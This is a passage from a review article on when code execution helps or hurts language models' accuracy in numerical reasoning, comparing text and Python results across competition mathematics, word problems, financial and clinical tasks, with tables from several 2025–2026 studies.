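The interpreter helps prevent mistakes, and *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) argues that it also enlarges the set of solutions a model can reach. In their argument, a trajectory is everything that appears in one attempt, including the results of tool calls. A model's support is the set of trajectories to which it gives a probability above zero. Its empirical support at a threshold ε contains only those with a probability of at least ε, which excludes solutions too rare to matter in practice.

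Their theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of a model with a tool contains everything in that of the same model without one, and more besides. The proof has two parts. A model with a tool can ignore it, so it can still produce any solution in text. To show that it can also do more, Lin and Xu imagine a problem that depends on a random oracle, a black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and repeats the same string if asked again. A model with access to the box simply looks up the string. A model without access has to guess it, so:

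$$q_{\text{text}}(y) = p_{\text{tool}}(y) \times 2^{-m}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the same correct trajectory *y* with and without the tool. For a string of 20 bits, *q* is about a million times smaller than *p*. At any threshold between the two probabilities, only the model with the tool can reach the solution.

Unlike a random oracle, a Python interpreter follows fixed rules, so a model could in principle work out the same result in text. Lin and Xu argue that code still has an advantage in token efficiency. A loop takes a few dozen tokens to write even if it checks ten million numbers, while checking them in text takes at least one token per number. Their experiments allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, so a model working in text could check at most 16,384 numbers. For any fixed token budget, some problems are too large to work through in text even though a program for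 them would fit.

This argument rules out some methods of calculating in text, but a model may still reach the answer by another method. A model can't add up the whole numbers from one to ten million term by term in text, but it can get the answer in one line with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Code helps most when no such shortcut exists or the model doesn't find it. The data must also reach the interpreter without the model having to write it out. Solving a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns takes one line of Python if the coefficients are in a file, but a model that had to type them out would need to write a million numbers.

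The claim that a model can ignore its tool is also weaker than it looks. The proof shows only that a model with a tool can give a worded solution a probability above zero, but the theorem requires a probability of at least ε. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and a model without tools finds a certain solution in text on 1.5 per cent of its attempts. If the same model uses Python half the time when a tool is available, the probability of that solution may fall to 0.75 per cent, below the threshold. The theorem holds for a model that can behave exactly as if it had no tool whenever that is best. Real models don't always do this, and some perform worse merely because a tool is available.

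Lin and Xu tested their theory by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to use Python on competition mathematics. They compared it with the original Qwen3-8B, which worked in text, on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. The model with Python solved 51.3 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, and the text model solved 35.9 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, they solved 82.0 and 68.4 per cent. The model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4 per cent of the 512) that the text model never solved, and failed on about nine (1.8 per cent) that the text model did solve.

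The gain was largest on problems that suit a standard algorithm, but it was still about 9 points at 256 attempts on the problems that depend most on mathematical insight. Some solutions combined insight with computation. For example, one problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 satisfy a condition about a polygon inside a circle. The model reduced the geometry to an equation, then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs.

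The nine lost problems could be bad luck, since a model may miss a rare solution even in 256 attempts. The model could also have lost them because it shifted attempts towards code, a possibility that the proof's assumptions exclude. The 79 gained problems are imperfect evidence too, because the model with Python had received extra training and the text model had not. Lin and Xu cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning in text improved the first attempt without adding to what a model could solve in many attempts. If that held here, the original model would be a fair comparison at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu also trained a text version but did not use it in this comparison.

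Experiments that train both a tool-using and a text-only version of a model give mixed results. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) compares the two on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the tool version solved 56.6 per cent of puzzles at the first attempt and the text version 50.6 per cent. With 16 attempts, the scores were 74.0 and 66.6 per cent. The advantage did not shrink with more attempts, although one would expect it to if the tool only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

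The comparison in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) is less favourable to tools. The tool version led by only 0.6 to 2.4 points at the first attempt on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on a set of graduate-level science questions. With eight attempts, it led by 1.9 points on AIME 2024 but trailed by 6.1 on AIME 2025 and by 0.9 on the science questions. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 6 points is about two problems. Although the paper presents its results as support for Lin and Xu, the eight-attempt scores do not consistently show that tools increase the number of problems a model can solve.

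Reinforcement learning may also improve a model more when the model has tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on agents that searched for documents instead of running Python. On tasks that required several linked searches, the trained agents solved problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts, mainly because they reasoned better about what they had found. If the same is true of agents that run Python, part of the 15.4 per cent that Lin and Xu attribute to the tool comes from the training.

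## On which numerical tasks does code help, and by how much?

Code helps most when a calculation is long but easy to set up. On such tasks, running Python has raised accuracy by 24 to 97 percentage points. In competition mathematics, models that can use the tool usually gain 4 to 18 points. They gain nothing on grade-school word problems, which current models solve more than 90% of the time without code.

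The earlier equation for formulation and execution predicts this pattern. If the interpreter never miscalculates and the model sets up problems equally well in words and in Python, the gain is the share of problems that the model sets up correctly but miscalculates in text:

$$\text{gain} \approx P(\text{formulation correct}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{execution correct} \mid \text{formulation correct})\bigr)$$

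The gain is therefore small if the model rarely miscalculates or rarely finds the right approach. It cannot exceed the model's error rate without code, so a model that scores 95 per cent in text can gain at most 5 percentage points. Under these assumptions, code cannot lower the score either, so a model that does worse with Python must be setting up problems less well or making errors in using the tool.

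### Long calculations, word problems and financial tables

The table compares scores in text with scores using Python. The puzzle results come from Koplow and colleagues, the six-digit word problems from Liu and Ran, the GSM8K results from Gao and colleagues, and the two sets of financial questions from Chen and colleagues. Each row uses a single model, except that Liu and Ran trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to work in text and another to use Python.

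| Task | Model and date | Items | Text (%) | Python (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-rule puzzle, 127 known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 100 in text, 50 with Python | 3 | 100 | 97 |
| Word problems with six-digit numbers | Qwen3-8B, 2026 | 500 | 38.4 | 95.0 | 56.6 |
| GSM8K with one large number | Codex, 2022 | 1,319 | under 25 | about 61 | at least 36 |
| FinQA | Codex, 2022 | 1,147 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 |
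| TAT-QA | Codex, 2022 | 1,668 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | Codex, 2022 | 1,319 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 6.4 |

The two GSM8K rows use the same problems with different numbers, so they are equally hard to set up. Dividing the text score by the Python score gives a rough estimate of how often Codex calculated correctly once it had the right setup. The estimate is 91 per cent with ordinary numbers and at most about 41 per cent when one number is large. This drop accounts for most of the difference between the 6-point gain from Python with ordinary numbers and the gain of 36 points or more with a large one.

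Financial questions often combine large numbers with a short formula. A typical FinQA question asks by what percentage an expense changed between two years, using figures that the company reports in thousands or millions of dollars. The same division suggests that, without Python, Codex calculated correctly in about 63 per cent of the cases it had set up correctly. Even with Python, it got more than a third of the questions wrong, and many of those errors must come from choosing the wrong figures or formula. The gain was smaller on TAT-QA, where many questions ask for a passage or a count from a report and need no arithmetic.

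The financial results are four years old, and a model such as GPT-5, which can add more than 2,000 small numbers in text, is unlikely to get a single percentage change wrong. Questions that draw on hundreds of rows may be harder. Zheng and colleagues found a 9-point gain on aggregation and computation tasks, but their models had the products' own tools in both conditions, so the gain is not measured against a model without tools.

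### Clinical calculators and sensor data

Doctors use many small formulas to estimate risks and doses. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, for example, estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg}}{72 \times \text{creatinine in mg/dL}} \quad (\times\, 0.85 \text{ for women})$$

The Cockcroft-Gault formula gives a creatinine clearance of 41.3 millilitres per minute for a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL. The arithmetic takes one line. It is harder to remember the formula, including the factor for women, and to pick the right weight and blood test from a patient's notes, which may contain several of each.

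MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests medical calculation with patient notes and 55 calculators. Without code, GPT-4 answered about half of its roughly 1,000 questions correctly when the prompt included a worked example. That score alone isn't enough to calculate the gain from code, but the gain should be well below the roughly 50 points GPT-4 missed, because Python would fix arithmetic errors but not a forgotten formula or a misread value.

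Sensor data look better suited to code, because a sensor can produce far more readings than a model could copy out. *Agent for Numerical Data Retrieval and Understanding* (Baud, Almuhisen and Midou, 2026) describes an agent that writes code and reasons over images. Physicists and the operators of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, use it to plan and analyse experiments. The agent did about as well as rival systems at classifying sensor data and interpreting time series, and better at retrieving information. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the gain from code.

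### Competition mathematics

Competition problems usually require some insight before calculation can start, but many also involve searching through cases. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) compared text and Python on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model that its developers had already trained to use both. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 reasoning models to mix reasoning with code, producing TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B.

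The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first in text and then with Python. AMC, AIME and HMMT are American competitions, and the other sets contain problems of similar or greater difficulty.

| Problem set (items) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, May 2025 | TRICE-4B, May 2026 | TRICE-30B, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (500) | 75.0 → 78.8 | | |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 45.2 → 59.3 | | |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 8.1 → 25.8 | | |
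| OlymMATH (100) | 3.4 → 18.4 | | |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 5.0 → 18.8 | 79.2 → 96.7 | 89.2 → 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (30) | | 71.3 → 86.7 | 81.7 → 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME (100) | | 58.5 → 71.3 | 71.0 → 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench (400) | | 61.0 → 68.9 | 72.3 → 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 (12) | | 5.6 → 13.9 | 0.0 → 16.7 |

Gains in points can mislead when the models being compared start from very different levels. On AIME 2025, the one set that all three models attempted, TRICE-30B gained the least from Python, at 10.0 points, but it had only 10.8 points left to gain, so Python removed more than 90 per cent of its errors. Qwen2.5-Math gained 13.8 points and still got four problems in five wrong. A program could prevent nearly all of TRICE-30B's mistakes, whereas Qwen2.5-Math mostly lacked a way to solve the problems.

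Scores on the smallest sets are also imprecise. All the APEX scores are multiples of 1/36, so TRICE-30B's rise from 0 to 16.7 per cent amounts to six correct answers out of 36.

With Python, a small model can outperform a much larger one that works in text. TRICE-30B scored 82.5 per cent on BeyondAIME, while Qwen3-235B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters, scored 71.8 per cent in text. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues had another model classify how TRICE-30B used code in the problems it solved, and found that it worked through small cases to find a pattern, or searched a large number of combinations, more often than it did exact arithmetic. The equation above leaves out this benefit because it represents formulation as finished before any code runs, whereas a model that computes the first ten cases and then spots the rule has used code to find its formulation.

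Reasoning at greater length can improve accuracy more than code does. A 7-billion-parameter model that Bai and colleagues trained to use Python averaged 34.4 per cent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlymMATH. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size that reasons at length in text, averaged 44.7 per cent, but it used 13,831 tokens per answer, compared with 1,726 for the model with Python. Qwen2.5-Math's large gains from Python were measured against fairly short worked solutions, so they would probably have been smaller against a baseline that reasoned for longer.

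### Algebra, combinatorics and geometry

The benefit also depends on the branch of mathematics. On AIME 2024 and OlymMATH, Bai and colleagues found that code brought substantial gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but marginal ones in geometry. Training the model to use code increased the gains in the other three branches and did little for geometry. The two sets contain 130 problems in total, with only a few dozen per branch, so a small difference between branches could be chance.

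Bai and colleagues explain that a geometry problem depends on formulation, because the right figure and relations have to be constructed at the start. A number-theory problem may be to count the integers below 1,000 that satisfy a condition, and a model can turn that into a loop almost word for word. A geometry problem may instead need an extra line in the diagram that isn't in the question. If the model misses it, the program returns the wrong length even though its arithmetic is correct.

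Some geometry problems, such as Lin and Xu's polygon problem, suit code once the model has found an equation. The branch of mathematics is therefore only a rough guide to whether code will help, and how much thought the model needs before it can write a program matters more. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that code helps more with problems that involve a difficult computation than with those that require a conceptual insight.

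In one study, researchers chose training problems by having a strong model attempt each problem several times with and without tools, then keeping those on which tools helped it most. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on examples from these problems scored 75.0 per cent with Python on HMMT 2025, compared with 69.6 per cent after training on a random selection. On BeyondAIME the difference was only 1.2 points.

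### Models trained and not trained to use Python

Two models can gain very different amounts from the same tool on the same kind of problem. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without tools on three sets of 500 mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems). SearchR1 was trained to use a search engine, and Tool-Star was trained to use several tools. The table shows percentage accuracy without tools and then with them.

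| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.6 → 86.8 | 93.8 → 92.0 | 30.8 → 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.0 → 85.0 | 93.6 → 91.4 | 32.2 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 → 87.4 | 96.8 → 88.0 | 34.8 → 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.6 → 92.2 | 77.4 → 76.6 | 17.4 → 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.8 → 94.0 | 98.4 → 98.8 | 63.8 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2 → 94.8 | 98.6 → 97.8 | 68.4 → 60.0 |
| SearchR1 | 47.6 → 33.4 | 38.0 → 35.2 | 11.4 → 14.8 |
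| Tool-Star | 85.2 → 85.0 | 75.4 → 73.2 | 19.0 → 15.2 |

Accuracy fell with tools in 17 of the 24 comparisons. The average drop was 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.4 on MATH and about 0.5 on Omni-MATH. With 500 problems, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's 8.4-point drop on Omni-MATH probably isn't. Tools helped on other tasks in the benchmark. On SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, they raised accuracy by an average of 25.9 points, because a search engine supplies facts the model lacks.

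Li and colleagues conclude that code helps with mathematics only if the model can first turn the problem into a correct procedure. A simpler explanation for the GSM8K and MATH results is that most of the models had little room to improve. Li and colleagues had tried to make GSM8K harder by keeping the 500 problems on which Qwen3-4B did worst in a screening run. It solved 55 per cent of them in that run but 89.6 per cent in the main test, still without tools.

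Neither explanation is enough for Omni-MATH, where the models had plenty of room to improve. Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points there without being trained to use Python. Lin and Xu's trained version of the same model beat the original by 15.4 points on hard problems from the same benchmark. The two results cover different selections of problems, and part of that lead may come from the training itself, but the comparison suggests that the untrained model missed most of the benefit Python could provide.

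Cheng, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast on BeyondAIME. Before training, access to Python lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score from 54.3 per cent in text to 50.3, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking's from 66.0 to 58.0. The smaller model called Python about once in every 14 answers and the larger one almost never, so they lost accuracy merely from having the tool available. After training, the smaller model gained 12.8 points from Python and the larger one 11.5.

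One counting problem shows what the training changed. Qwen3-30B-Thinking first worked in words, using Burnside's lemma, which counts distinct patterns by averaging over all the symmetries of a shape. The average has to be a whole number, but the model got 75.625. It called Python only after that, and it copied the same wrong assumption into the program, which dropped the fraction and returned 75. TRICE-30B used the same method but ran code as it went, used each result in the next step, and reached the correct answer, 88.

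Some of TRICE's improvement came from better reasoning. On an unweighted average of the five problem sets, the original 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.1 per cent without Python. TRICE-4B scored 55.1 per cent without Python and 67.5 per cent with it, so training added 2.0 points without Python and using Python added another 12.4. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the corresponding gains were 3.6 and 11.4 points.

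Training can also make the gain from a tool look larger than it is. At an early stage, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model only on examples that used tools. It then scored 53.5 per cent on BeyondAIME with Python and 34.1 in text, an apparent gain of 19.4 points, but the original model had scored 54.3 in text. Without an interpreter, the trained model still wrote programs, invented their output, and ran out of tokens on 44 per cent of its answers. When the researchers added examples of reasoning in words, its text score recovered to 49.0 and its Python score barely changed, at 53.0, so the apparent gain shrank to 4 points. A fair estimate of what Python adds should therefore compare it with the best available text version of the model.

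Models trained to use tools don't always do better with them, either. Tool-Star scored slightly lower with tools than without them on all three sets in TIDE-Bench. This may be because Li and colleagues ran every model in a common framework, which might not have matched the format Tool-Star had learned for calling tools.

### Frontier models in their developers' own documents

Developers' tables for the newest models are of little use for measuring the gain from code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, has only one score labelled "with tools", 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects. The page gives no score without tools for comparison, so the gain cannot be computed. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.2 per cent with tools according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic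 lists no score on the exam for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, it gives only scores without tools, 73.4 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 72.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Two other models from 2026 have scores on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of how Anthropic ran the test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a Chinese model, scored 42.7 per cent without tools and 60.0 with them, according to its developer's own figures, which LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces.

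Neither gap measures the benefit of running code alone. Mythos Preview could run programs, search the web and open pages, and it could work through up to 3 million tokens by condensing its earlier context. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked answers wrong if the model had found them there. But the model could still look up other facts, and many of the questions are not numerical. DeepSeek does not specify which tools its model had. Its gap of 17.3 points is more than twice Mythos Preview's 7.9, which could be due to the tools, the search results or the lower starting score.

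For GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November 2026, OpenAI highlights tests of agents. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and by 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Both figures compare one agent with another, so neither measures an agent's gain over a bare model. In pure mathematics, existing tests may soon leave little room to measure such a gain. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, so even if that score came from text alone, Python could add at most 2.4 points.

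Better evidence about strong models comes from testing the same model with and without tools. GPT-5.4 gained 11.4 points from running code on the algorithmic problems of the three-route experiment, but lost 8.4 points on Omni-MATH when Li and colleagues gave it tools. The two teams used different prompts and scaffolds, which may account for part of the difference. The results still fit the general pattern, since sorting a list or finding a short route is easy to express as a program and most olympiad problems are not.

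## When does access to a tool lower accuracy?

Access to a tool can lower accuracy when a model already solves the problems well in text, or when it cannot use the tool properly for the task. Measured losses range from about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 on easy word problems to 57 points for a smaller model on a number puzzle. Worked examples and training can recover much of the loss.

The interpreter calculates correctly, so the errors come from the steps around it. The model must follow a tool-calling format, decide when to make a call and use the result, and it may make a mistake at any of these steps on a problem it would have solved in words. The accuracy it loses this way, not counting any benefit from the tool, is the protocol cost. Lin and Xu's theorem, which assumes that a model can ignore its tool, does not account for this loss.

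### The tool-use tax

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy lost to the tool-use protocol, which they call a tool-use tax, by adding the parts of an agent one at a time. They used 500 word problems from GSM8K, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting or redundant sentences. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. A distracting version might add that clips often sell in bulk, or that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

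The models first reasoned in words, then worked with a prompt in the style of a tool-calling agent but no tool, then with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, and finally with a working calculator. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 85.44 | 91.40 | 90.72 |
| Tool-style prompt, no tool | 84.84 | 78.56 | 86.76 |
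| Dummy calculator | 30.64 | 50.92 | 48.84 |
| Working calculator | 52.08 | 75.76 | 76.60 |

The differences between neighbouring rows add up to the whole gap. For GPT-4.1-mini, the sum is:

$$\underbrace{-3.96}_{\text{prompt style}}\;\underbrace{-\,37.92}_{\text{calling loop}}\;\underbrace{+\,27.76}_{\text{working tool}} = -14.12$$

The agent's prompt told the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. When the dummy calculator returns nothing, a model that obeys this instruction has no permitted way to reach the answer. The instruction therefore inflates the two large terms, the loss with the dummy calculator and the recovery with the working one, by the same amount. The net loss of 14 points is more reliable because it does not depend on the dummy.

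The net loss is partly due to these particular prompts. The prompt for reasoning in words asked the model to write out its calculation first, while the agent's prompt asked for an explanation only after the final answer.

On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2 per cent when it reasoned in words and 75.4 per cent with the calculator. This gap of 17.8 points is larger than the average gap of 13.2 points on the altered versions, so the distracting sentences did not cause the drop in accuracy.

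The calculator also helped with few problems. GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 problems with the working calculator that it had failed with the dummy, but it had already solved 744 of them in words. Only the remaining 36, out of 2,500 problems across all versions, seemed to require the tool.

Many of the failures came from stopping too early. In 297 of its 585 wrong answers with the working calculator, GPT-4.1-mini made too few successful calls to complete the calculation. In another test, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model entered. Qwen3-4B then scored 89.2 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2 per cent, still well below its score when working in words. GPT-4.1-mini must sometimes have skipped the call or failed to report the correct answer the tool returned.

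A code-executing agent would probably lose less accuracy than these models did. Their tool was a calculator called as a function, whereas a Python program can carry out a whole calculation at once. The word problems were easy, which left GPT-4.1-mini at most 9 points to gain, and the models were small or old by 2026 standards. The loss also depends on the task. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several passages, models with search and calculation tools scored only 0.6 to 2.5 points lower than when they reasoned in words.

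### CodeAct with and without examples

Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested CodeAct itself in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*. They gave four models a Python loop of up to ten turns, first with instructions only and then with two worked examples in the prompt. They call the version with examples CodeAdapt.

The models wrote the examples themselves. Each model attempted each of five training problems six times. To test its better solutions, the researchers placed each one in the prompt while the model tried the other four problems. They kept the two solutions that helped most.

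One of the eight tasks was a version of Countdown in which the model must use every whole number from 1 to 10 exactly once to reach a target between 1 and 100. Another was AIME, the mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage correct for two of the models and for a related model that its developer trained to reason at length in text.

| Model and task | Text | CodeAct | CodeAdapt | Related reasoning model |
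|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B, Countdown | 94.7 | 37.9 | 87.4 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B, AIME | 58.8 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek V3, Countdown | 22.1 | 12.6 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek V3, AIME | 34.1 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 70.6 |

The same loop lowered Qwen 3's accuracy by almost 57 points on Countdown and raised it by 13 on AIME. The Countdown puzzle is easy to solve by reasoning in words. The numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 55, and changing a plus to a minus lowers the total by twice that number, so subtracting 7 and 8 instead of adding them gives 25. A program that tries every order of the numbers with every choice of operators has to check nearly a trillion combinations, even without brackets, and code in these tests had 60 seconds per turn. Zhang, Colas and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to write a good program for the puzzle even where one exists.

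With two examples, Qwen 3 recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, but DeepSeek V3's results depended heavily on which examples it was given. It solved 14.7 per cent of the Countdown puzzles with examples chosen only for their own scores, and 71.6 per cent with examples that had helped on other problems. Two solutions worked in words, without code, also raised DeepSeek V3 from 22.1 to 50.5 per cent, more than half of its total gain.

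Averaged over all eight tasks, three of the four models did better with CodeAdapt than their reasoning counterparts did in text. For example, DeepSeek V3 scored 67.2 per cent with CodeAdapt, while DeepSeek R1 scored 54.7 per cent in text. But this average gives every problem equal weight, and more than half of the 918 problems tested whether a model could follow instructions, such as to write a paragraph whose sentences end in given words.

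Results on the mathematical and logical tasks were mixed. Across the four pairs, CodeAdapt beat the reasoning models on Countdown by 89.5 to 81.6 per cent and tied with them on logic puzzles. The reasoning models led on AIME by 71.8 to 48.8 per cent, so on competition mathematics a Python loop and two examples did not make up for training in long reasoning.

### Unfamiliar formats

A model may write Python well and still fail to use it through a particular scaffold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen 2.5 models tended to lose accuracy on MATH500 and AIME when given a Python tool. The models' code often did not print the result, so the interpreter returned nothing. In a third of Qwen2.5-72B's runs on AIME 2024, at least one call returned either no output or an error. The models also sometimes wrapped their code in markers learned in training instead of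 those the scaffold required, so the code never ran.

The Qwen2.5-Math model that Bai and colleagues tested did score higher on AIME with Python, which suggests that its training with the tool mattered more than general knowledge of Python.

Training on one format can also make a model dependent on it. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for web research, had learned to call a tool named "search" with a list of queries. In Su and colleagues' scaffold, the tool was named "google_search_tool", and every run on SimpleQA contained a formatting error. The model answered 4.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while nearly all the other models scored between 50 and 93 per cent.

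Tools can also shorten a model's written reasoning, and accuracy can then fall or rise. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports a test of several models on mathematics with and without tools. With tools, Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote 31 per cent fewer reasoning tokens and lost 4.1 points. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model of the same size built for programming, wrote 43 per cent fewer and gained 10.5 points. Shorter written reasoning seems harmless when code replaces the omitted steps.

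### Choosing between code and text

A model can also lose accuracy by not using the tool. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and asked it to multiply numbers of increasing length. It multiplied short numbers correctly in text and long ones correctly with code. With numbers of intermediate length, it often answered in text and got the answer wrong, and it scored 84 per cent overall. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, though weaker models, used code as soon as the numbers grew slightly longer and got every answer right.

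Telling a model to use code does not solve the problem, because the model can write a program that does no useful computation. In the Game of 24, the solver combines a few given numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o succeeded 23 per cent of the time when told to use text and only 5 per cent when told to use code. Its programs often checked particular guesses, much like reasoning in words, instead of searching through the combinations. The same model scored 88 per cent when the researchers added the standard instructions of AutoGen, a framework for building agents, to the question.

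Writing code lowers accuracy on some tasks that a program could solve. On questions about dates, GPT-4o scored 88 per cent when it reasoned in text and 64 per cent when it wrote code. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues think that the code format left the model less room to reason.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and call a tool for work it already does well. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces tasks at three levels of difficulty, from adding 20 and 20 to arithmetic with trillions. With no instructions on when to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B called them 1,482 times on 750 easy tasks.

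Su and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen3-235B-Instruct. In 81 per cent of its runs on MATH500, the model worked out an answer in words before calling Python to check it. They estimate that runs with this pattern needed 1.77 times as much computation as runs without it.

Unnecessary calls waste time and money, but they do not always lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues used a method described below to cut an average of 0.66 calls per easy task, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A redundant call lowers accuracy only if the model then misreads the result, breaks the format or abandons a correct line of reasoning.

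### Training, gates and combined answers

Asking a model to call tools less often is a poor remedy. Sun and colleagues told six models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. The models made 0.46 fewer calls per task, but their accuracy fell by 8.4 points overall and by 11.1 on the hard tasks, where they needed the tool. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool could be worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent because it described the tool call instead of producing a valid one.

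The models' internal states predicted whether they needed the tool better than their words did. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal state just before it began to answer, to predict whether the model would fail without the tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. It was nearly as accurate among tasks of similar difficulty, so it was not merely separating easy tasks from hard ones.

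The researchers used the probe's prediction to decide whether the scaffold started the model's answer with a sentence saying that the model could solve the task directly or one saying that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 0.48 per task, or 38 per cent, with a loss of 1.7 points. On hard tasks, the loss was 0.8 points. The method requires access to the model's internal state, so outside developers can't use it on closed models.

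Zhang, Xiong and colleagues built a gate to address the opposite problem, in which the model stops calling the tool too soon. When the model tries to give its final answer, a small neural network estimates from the run so far whether another calculator call would help. If so, the scaffold prompts the model to check its work and call the tool again. On held-out problems, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6 to 69.1 per cent, and adding a prompt to reason in words before the next call raised it to 74.9. The same combination added about 4 points for Qwen3-32B and less than one for GPT-4.1-mini.

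The gate triggered another call whenever it estimated at least a 5 per cent chance of a benefit. Because this threshold is so low, much of the improvement may come from the extra check and little from the network's estimates. All three models still did better when they reasoned in words without any tool, so that remains the simplest remedy on problems this easy.

Training can increase or decrease how often models call tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers makes models call tools more often. During such training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. The researchers then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct answer. In tests on GSM8K and AIME, the new reward cut the average from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, while accuracy fell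 by about one point.

Zeng and colleagues also trained ReTool-32B, a model that already used tools, to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over solutions with many. Its score on GSM8K rose from 87.3 to 94.2 per cent as its calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem. This is some evidence that the extra calls had lowered its accuracy. But the training examples came from GSM8K's training set, so practice on similar problems may explain part of the gain.

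Another option is for the model to solve each problem in both text and code, then combine the results. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues scored each method on 14 tasks relative to the best method on each. GPT-4o averaged about 80 per cent with either text or code alone and 88 per cent when it compared a text answer with a code answer. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model that they tested on five of the tasks, code alone scored 93 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. The combined method also takes more computation because the model has to solve every problem twice.

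### Frontier models

Some frontier models still lose accuracy on easy problems when they have access to tools, though their gains on hard ones can be very large. Zeng and colleagues had each model answer the GSM8K questions eight times without tools. They classed a question as easy for a model that answered it correctly at least four times, and as hard otherwise. They then let each model use Python whenever it chose. The table shows percentage accuracy without and then with access to Python. ReTool-32B and SimpleTIR-7B are smaller models trained specifically to use tools.

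| Model | Easy questions | Calls per easy question | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 → 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.0 → 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 → 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 → 94.2 | 0.98 | 9.0 → 20.1 |
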